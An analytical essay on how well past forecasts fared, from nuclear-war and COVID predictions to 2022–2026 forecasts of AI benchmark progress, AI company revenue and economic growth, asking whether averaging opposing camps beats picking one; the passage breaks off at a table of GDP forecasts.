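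In December 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons. By the end of 1970 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war, and none had gone off by accident. A forecast of no explosions was the closest, but this only partly tests Snow's prediction, because he assumed no agreement on restrictions and a 1963 treaty banned most nuclear tests.

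In his farewell address, quoted in Humphry (1982), President Jimmy Carter warned that it was "only a matter of time" before madness or miscalculation unleashed nuclear weapons. Carter gave no deadline, so his warning could not be proved wrong, though it could still come true.

Forecasts that state probabilities provide a better test. In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The first two deadlines have passed, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) score the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. For the 25 years to 2022, the 11 specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 11%, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in that time, so the specialists got the better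 Brier score over the two deadlines, 0.01 against 0.06.

One war before 2007 would have reversed that ranking, giving the specialists a worse score (0.85) than the others (0.73). Tetlock and colleagues call it a logical truth that whoever dismisses a risk most firmly looks best until the event happens. The absence of a war is also weak evidence about who was right. Its probability was 89% by the specialists' forecasts and 82% by the others', so a reader who was undecided in 1997 should have moved only from 50% to 52% in the specialists' favour.

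The same forecasters overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons but underestimated how many borders would change. On those questions, a simple average of the forecasts beat most individual forecasters at every time range, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

### When alarm was too weak

Eighteen American infectious disease modellers forecast on 16 and 17 March 2020 how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that the modellers' combined forecast gave an 80% chance of a figure between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual figure, 139,061, was higher than 15 of the 18 had thought possible. Reported cases had quadrupled in the final week. Any average of the 18 forecasts was bound to be too low, and the few most alarmed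 modellers were the closest.

That was one of 13 weekly surveys, each answered by about 19 experts, that McAndrew and Reich ran between February and May (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). In the first four surveys, the linear pool's median forecast of cases at the end of the same week was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, after the experts had begun to get feedback on their forecasts, the average error was 2.5%. Across all the questions McAndrew and Reich could score, the pool ranked in the top half of the forecasts 82% of the time but was rarely the best. So it usually beat an expert picked at random, which is close to standard (a), but seldom met standard (b).

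British forecasts made that April were also too low. Recchia and colleagues asked 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the United Kingdom would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median expert said 30,000 and the median member of the public 20,000, but the official count was 75,346. Averaging the two medians gives 25,000, which is less accurate than the experts' figure because both groups erred in the same direction, as with solar power.

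Forecasts don't always err in that direction, even within one field. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, researchers published seven best-case forecasts, and four still exceeded the final death toll.

### Boomsters and doomsters

Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock ran a much larger test that didn't rely on famous cases. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists who made some 28,000 predictions. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book on the results, each question had three possible outcomes, such as slow, middling or fast economic growth, and the experts assigned a probability to each. The average expert barely beat someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance, and did worse than simple rules that extended recent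 trends.

The worst forecasters explained everything through one big idea. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes a passage describing some of them as "doomsters", who thought the world was running out of everything, and others as "boomsters", who thought it could find an affordable substitute for anything. Ehrlich fits the first description well, and Simon the second. Being an optimist or a pessimist made no difference to accuracy. However, LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, reports that moderates did better than extremists at both ends of the scale. The extremists expected too much change, for the better if they were optimists and for the worse if they were pessimists.

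Averaging forecasts helps only when their errors run in opposite directions. Tetlock called experts with one big idea hedgehogs and more eclectic experts foxes. According to Collins, the hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. The two averages were about equally accurate, even though individual foxes were much more accurate than individual hedgehogs.

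This is good evidence for averaging people with opposed and extreme views, at least on political and economic questions. It falls short of standard (b) because it compares the average with individuals, not with the average boomster or the average doomster. Most of the questions also covered only a few years. Some hedgehogs protested that they would turn out to be right in the long run, but as Collins notes, they disagreed so much that only a few of them could be.

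### What quiet years rule out

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this is weaker evidence that the risk is small than it might seem.

If the risk is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Tetlock and colleagues use the same formula to show how small risks add up: at 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63.4%. To find the highest risk that a quiet record leaves open at 95% confidence, set the chance of that record at 5%:

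(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The table gives exact values because this approximation is inaccurate for short records.

| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | Chance of the event in the next 25 years at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 | 11% | 95% |
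| 81 | 3.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7% |

The 81 years since 1945 are therefore compatible with a 60% chance of nuclear war in the next 25. That is an upper limit, and a much lower risk fits the record better. But the record doesn't separate moderate risks from small ones very well. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44% if the annual risk is 1% and 92% if it is 0.1%. Someone who initially considered those two risks equally likely should still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance of being correct.

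The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and the first row of the table shows that four years without a disaster can rule out little. The assumption of a constant risk also fits AI badly, because the concerned camp worries about systems more capable than those used so far.

### Extinction leaves no witnesses

Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so every list of past extinction forecasts has a success rate of zero, however high the risk was. Forecasts of famines, price rises and epidemics don't have this problem, because people are left to check them even when they come true.

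If 1,000 planets faced a 1% annual risk of extinction and another 1,000 faced a 0.01% risk, about 366 of the first group and 990 of the second would still have inhabitants after a century. On all of these surviving planets, every forecast of extinction within that century would have been wrong. Philosophers disagree about what the inhabitants should infer. Some think they learn nothing from their survival, since they could not have observed anything else. Others think it is evidence of low risk, because finding oneself alive is more likely where the risk is low. Even on that view, a century of survival favours the lower risk by a factor of only 2.7.

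This argument applies to only part of the AI debate. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence, subject to the limits in the table. For extinction, people must rely on indirect evidence, such as smaller disasters and close calls, and they disagree about how to interpret that too. Among Tetlock's 1997 forecasters, those who thought there had been more close calls in the Cold War gave higher probabilities of a future nuclear war.

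### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Y2K is a disputed example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900, so experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

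Defenders of the warnings credit the repairs with preventing disaster. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and had little trouble either. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for everyone. The sceptics' comparison suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated, but it can't show what would have happened to a heavily computerised country that repaired nothing. A middle forecast of costly but survivable failures may well have been the best one for a world without repairs, but nobody can check it.

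Forecasters can abuse this excuse because they can use it for any disaster that didn't happen. One check is whether the forecast was conditional when it was made. Snow made a conditional forecast, and he could have argued that fear of nuclear war helped bring about the treaty of 1963. Ehrlich's book said that mass starvation would come whatever people did. Another check is how much time people had to react. The modellers of March 2020 forecast less than two weeks ahead, which left little time for their forecasts to change the outcome.

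### What failed alarms still show

The record of false alarms still counts as evidence, even after allowing for survivorship and for warnings that prevented the disasters they predicted. Billions of people saw forecasts of famine and shortage fail, and those failures show that people raise alarms about dangers that turn out to be small. This makes any new alarm weaker evidence of danger.

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of being real before experts comment, and experts raise the alarm for 90% of real dangers. An alarm lifts the probability to 23% if they also raise it for 3% of unreal dangers, but only to 2.9% if they raise it for 30% of them. A false-alarm rate can't push the probability below the initial 1%, so a lower estimate requires evidence about the danger itself.

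We can also estimate a starting probability from the record alone. A rule from the mathematician Laplace treats every success rate as equally likely at first. After *n* failed forecasts and no successes, it gives the next forecast a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of coming true. After thirty failed forecasts of global catastrophe, that chance would be 3%. This is far below the concerned camp's median of 20%, which the rule would give after only three failures, but about 26 times the sceptical camp's 0.12%, which would take more than 830 failures.

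The rule favours alarmists because it starts by assuming that half of all prophecies of doom come true, which few people would believe. The count also depends on which forecasts are included, and some forecasts of epidemics have come true. Still, a record of failed alarms is a fair reason to start with a probability well below the alarmed camp's estimate. The sceptical camp needs other arguments to lower it to one in a thousand.

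## Since 2022, has AI progress landed between the camps?

AI progress has usually not landed between the camps if they are superforecasters and domain experts. On most of the questions about AI's abilities that now have answers, both groups underestimated progress, so their average was less accurate than the forecast of the group that predicted faster progress, and it failed standard (b). The average does better if company leaders or the *AI 2027* scenario count as the fast camp, because their forecasts were mostly too fast.

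### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), partly to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the biggest surprises, four in AI and two in climate technology.

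Three of the four AI surprises were scores on tests for language models. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability that each group gave to each result.

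| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Average | Outcome | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | Happened | Experts |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% | Happened | Experts |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | Happened | Experts |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | Happened | Experts |
| Mean of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% | – | Experts |
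| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $4.00/kg | $7.50/kg | Superforecasters |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.01 | Superforecasters |

The average scored worse than the experts on all four AI questions. It could have beaten both camps overall only if each camp had been closer to the outcome on some questions. The experts' mean Brier score was 0.58, the superforecasters' was 0.82 and the average's was 0.69. A camp picked at random has an expected score of 0.70, so the average met standard (a) by less than 0.01.

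Under standard (c), a reader in 2022 who chose one camp would have done better than the average, in expectation, if they had more than a 53% chance of picking the experts. The other ways of pooling would have done worse than the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds gives the olympiad medal a 4.5% chance. Doubling that forecast's distance from 50% in log odds, as extremizers often do, lowers it to about 0.2%.

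The percentages make the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. If each percentage is the probability given to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster would average only about 50%. The experts averaged half of that and the superforecasters a fifth of it. All four results also reflect the same few years of progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

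On the two climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the superforecasters were closer. The experts had expected more technical change than the superforecasters on all six questions, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Neither group was reliably better, which would normally favour averaging. But the outcome was more extreme than both groups expected on all six, so the average lost every time. (The institute chose these six because they were surprising, so they exaggerate how often both groups missed on the same side.)

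Averaging looks much better across all 38 questions. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

This large gain is compatible with the losses in the table, because taking the median of 169 people's forecasts removes most of the scatter between individuals but not the errors that both groups share.

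The institute also found no sign that the median forecast of all participants beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though it may have been slightly better than a rule that predicted no change. Individual forecasters did worse than both rules, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### A one-year test with a faster crowd

The next test used people who expected much faster progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the survey asked 421 people how AI would do by the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter.

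Epoch AI analysed the results a year later. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So most respondents were in the concerned camp, and even those who gave later dates expected such machines sooner than is typical in other surveys.

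| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended AI research tasks | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
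| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The large miss on Cybench had at least two causes. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The survey also gave respondents a starting score of 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

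These respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of those ranges contained it.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines in 2030 or earlier with those who expected them later. The early-date group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ranged from about −6 to 2, with higher being better. The late-date group averaged 0.059 and the early-date group −0.014, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

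Epoch AI shows the two groups' separate forecasts only in charts and doesn't give the figures needed to score their midpoint. But when forecasts are scored by squared error over many questions, the average of two equally accurate forecasters beats both unless their errors are perfectly correlated. The midpoint would therefore probably have beaten both groups, though not by much if their errors were similar.

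A near-tie on benchmarks doesn't show that the two groups' AGI dates are equally good. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how close an AI with high benchmark scores is to doing real jobs. People who disagree about that can make the same benchmark forecasts and still differ by decades on AGI.

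The midpoint between two groups of forecasters is easier to estimate for FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it, so the two medians were about 11% and 51%.

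Those two forecasts fell on either side of the result, but their average, 31%, was no closer than the later group's forecast. The earlier group's error was three times the later group's, the point at which a simple average stops beating the better forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. Weighting the groups by size gives an average of 37%, closer than either group's forecast, and the median of all respondents was closer still. There was also good reason to give the later group more weight, since its members had seen a relevant result that the others hadn't.

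Members of the fast camp did well individually. Out of 413 people on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th, his colleague Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among those who forecast before o3. Lifland, who chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes, kept his own entry anonymous. Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo each overestimated progress on their worst question, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks.

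The strongest forecasters sometimes overshot on benchmarks where the median was about right or too low. A median can work well when some forecasts are too high and others too low, and this one did on capabilities. It did much worse on revenue and public concern.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

LEAP's panelists, who answered later and with more evidence, expected slower progress than the AI Digest respondents. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

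The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so anyone who expected less than 32% by the end of 2026 also expected less than 32% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents, who expected faster progress, forecast 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Averaging their forecast with a typical LEAP panelist's would have given 36% or less, so on this benchmark the faster group was more accurate than the average.

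LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, has a similar record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, and the difference may come from the benchmark's changing set of problems. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, so any average of those three groups would also have been far too low.

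Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, so averaging them would have made little difference. In spring 2026, the experts forecast 3.4 hours, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The best measurement when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In under three weeks, the best measurement had passed the public's year-end forecast and come close to the other two.

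In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. By 2026, they expected slightly faster progress than the experts, both on this question and on the date of AGI, so a rule such as "experts expect faster progress" would have gone out of date within four years.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October,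 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The comparisons below assume the Navier–Stokes solution is correct.

| Who forecast | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium-type problem |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
| Metaculus users | Median date of December 2035 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% chance by December 2027 |

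The Metaculus date comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Only 17 people had answered, and the question has stricter conditions. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which could add a few years. Even so, averaging Metaculus' 2035 with the researchers' 2054 gives a date around 2045, which is nearly two decades late, while the Metaculus date alone is about nine years late.

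The LEAP question, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), was easier because it also counted AI that substantially helped people reach a solution. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. The average of the two, 55.5%, has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the 81% forecast and 0.49 for the 30% forecast.

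A few people expected this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". A forecast between theirs would have been less accurate than Schmidt's.

Surveys of AI researchers are often criticised because people who choose the field, or choose to answer, may be too optimistic about it, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses. Such a bias should make the dates too early, so it can't explain a date that was 28 years too late. In the same series of surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task had already moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. One revision is weak evidence of bias, but forecasters who keep revising in the same direction probably started with one.

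### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

The comparison changes when the fast camp includes people who run AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If the experts' forecasts have been too slow and the leaders' too fast, AI progress has landed between them.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Three of the five came from company leaders, and all three missed:

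- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only correct forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

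Three forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. A verdict of "missed" could also mean that a forecast was six months early or twenty years early. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months.

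Another forecast from the fast camp is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions. Three were on track by mid-2026, four were undecided, and one, that freely available models would become less important, was clearly wrong.

The best-documented fast forecast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all coding work early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's authors, estimates that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual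 predictions gives 75%, but the authors think this gives too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions.

Some of AI 2027's predictions were clearly wrong. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors now estimate a lead of at most two months. They also concluded that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research when they wrote it. Most of its qualitative predictions for 2025, such as that agents would be useful but unreliable, were on pace.

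*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. It also counted one more miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would.

As Todd points out, *AI 2027* describes the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Treating it as the fast camp's forecast makes that camp look more extreme than it was.

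*AI 2027* places superintelligence about 2.7 years after its publication. The median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, about 25 years after the scenario came out, which is roughly 11% of the scenario's pace. As a rough calculation, averaging the two paces gives about 55% of the scenario's pace.

| Actual pace, as a share of *AI 2027*'s | *AI 2027* misses by | Experts miss by | Average misses by | Closest |
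|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (February estimate) | 35 points | 54 points | 10 points | Average |
| 70% (low end, August) | 30 | 59 | 15 | Average |
| 90% (high end, August) | 10 | 79 | 35 | *AI 2027* |

The fast camp's forecast is closer than the average if the pace is above about 78%, which is inside the August range. Progress since 2025 is therefore consistent with a win for either one. Converting dates to pace is crude, since AGI and superintelligence are different milestones and progress may not be steady.

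If we average dates instead of paces, the fast camp clearly beats the average, even at the slowest pace in the table, 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If progress continued at that pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, about a year and a half after the scenario's date. The average of 2027 and 2050 is about 2039, which would be nearly ten years too late.

The experts and *AI 2027* can also be compared on the length of software task that AI will complete with 80% success at the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, run at the scenario's speed, gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, the experts' median will be the closest, off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.4 for the geometric mean of the two forecasts (20 hours) and 20 for the scenario.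 The geometric mean would beat both only if the final figure is between about 8 and 49 hours.

The truth does fall between the experts' forecasts and those of a camp that expected faster progress, but not reliably near the middle. The experts may be closer on the length of tasks, while the scenario is closer on dates and perhaps on overall pace.

Even the forecasters who expected the fastest progress have recently underestimated it on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From that, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. Less than three months before, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. If the scenario is also too slow, averaging it with the experts'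 slower forecast makes it less accurate.

The AI Futures Project has at least erred in both directions, since its members moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, and the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had already moved their forecasts to earlier dates. This pattern is stronger evidence that the experts tend to expect too little progress than that the AI Futures Project tends to expect too much.

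### What Todd's scoring leaves out

Todd compared these groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His own mistakes are direct evidence about taking a middle position. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or the slower one would return. Todd often forecast halfway between the two trends, and those forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

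Todd also blames a mistake about percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise by only another two points will guess far too low. People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both easily make this mistake, because it comes from how they read the numbers. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

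The ranking has weaknesses. Todd's earliest numbers and many of the company leaders' statements were informal, so deciding what would have counted as correct takes judgement. Todd also scores himself, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the results support his side. The ranking also covers only one 18-month period of unusually fast progress. If the slower trend had returned, the same superforecasters might have looked best.

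Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also introduces a bias. A forecast that AI will score 33% by the end of 2030 may turn out too low at any time, but we can't know it was too high until 2031. A list of forecasts that AI has already overtaken therefore contains only forecasts that were too slow. Old AGI predictions have the opposite bias, because only the forecasts that were too early have failed so far.

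The bias can't explain everything, because the XPT, the AI Digest survey and the end-of-2025 FrontierMath comparison all had fixed deadlines. In the XPT, both groups predicted much slower AI progress than occurred. In the AI Digest survey, a crowd with fast timelines predicted about the right amount of progress or too little on four of five benchmarks. AI's progress did surprise forecasters, but the number of LEAP questions that AI has overtaken exaggerates how general that surprise was.

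More XPT questions will reach their deadlines in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

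## On money, jobs and harm, has the middle done better?

The middle has not clearly done better. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even the fast camp expected, while employment and economic growth have stayed close to the calmer forecasts. To meet standard (b), the average of two forecasts must beat the closer one. That happens only when the outcome lands well inside the gap between them, and few of these outcomes have.

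Epoch AI relays a popular view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI gets more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, it makes sense to use the short-timeline forecasts for test scores and the long-timeline forecasts for the economy, rather than averaging the two or picking one camp for both.

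### Revenue and public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, half of whom expected human-level machines by 2030, also forecast the combined annualised revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so averaging their forecast with any lower one would have made it less accurate.

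Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it actually grew 4.8 times.

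Revenue forecasts for 2026 have again been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies were at $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which was too fast on most other measures, projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then.

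A middle forecast could still be the most accurate here. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. Averaging that with the $90 billion forecast gives about $158 billion, which will be the closest of the three if the final figure is between about $124 billion and $191 billion.

On public concern, the AI Digest respondents erred the other way. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 0.2 percentage points, the respondents' median missed by 1.4, and the average of the two would have missed by 0.6. (The question is a poor measure of worry, because someone can be very worried about AI and still name something else first.)

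### Paid projects and everyday use

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, but some may be paying to experiment. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests usefulness more directly by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On the same test, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort in November 2026, and about 21% for two other leading models.

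The 2.5% result was good evidence for Patel's view, because models of that period already did very well on many tests. Thirteen months later, the index is evidence against it. But freelance projects tend to be self-contained, unlike most jobs. An agent that completes 41% of such projects to a professional standard fails at the other 59%, so somebody has to check its work.

AI adoption looks slow or fast depending on what you count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) finds that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Large firms use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of workers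 used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024.

In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected AI adoption to reach 22% within six months, but by early May it was still no higher than 20%. Most LEAP forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the share of work that AI assists. They expected 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd reports 5.7%.

### What economists expected

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary even more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The lowest well-known estimate is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour over a decade. At the high end, Erdil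 and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Some papers on explosive growth discuss rates of around 30% a year.

Acemoglu and the growth theorists don't necessarily contradict each other. Acemoglu assumes that AI will profitably take over only a small part of work in the near term. In the explosive-growth models, AI takes over both production and research, so more output pays for more machines and ideas, which raise output further. An average of 0.07 points and 30% wouldn't describe the result of either assumption.

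The best survey of opinion between these extremes is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast the American economy as they expected it to turn out, and again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

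- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over five years.

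| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
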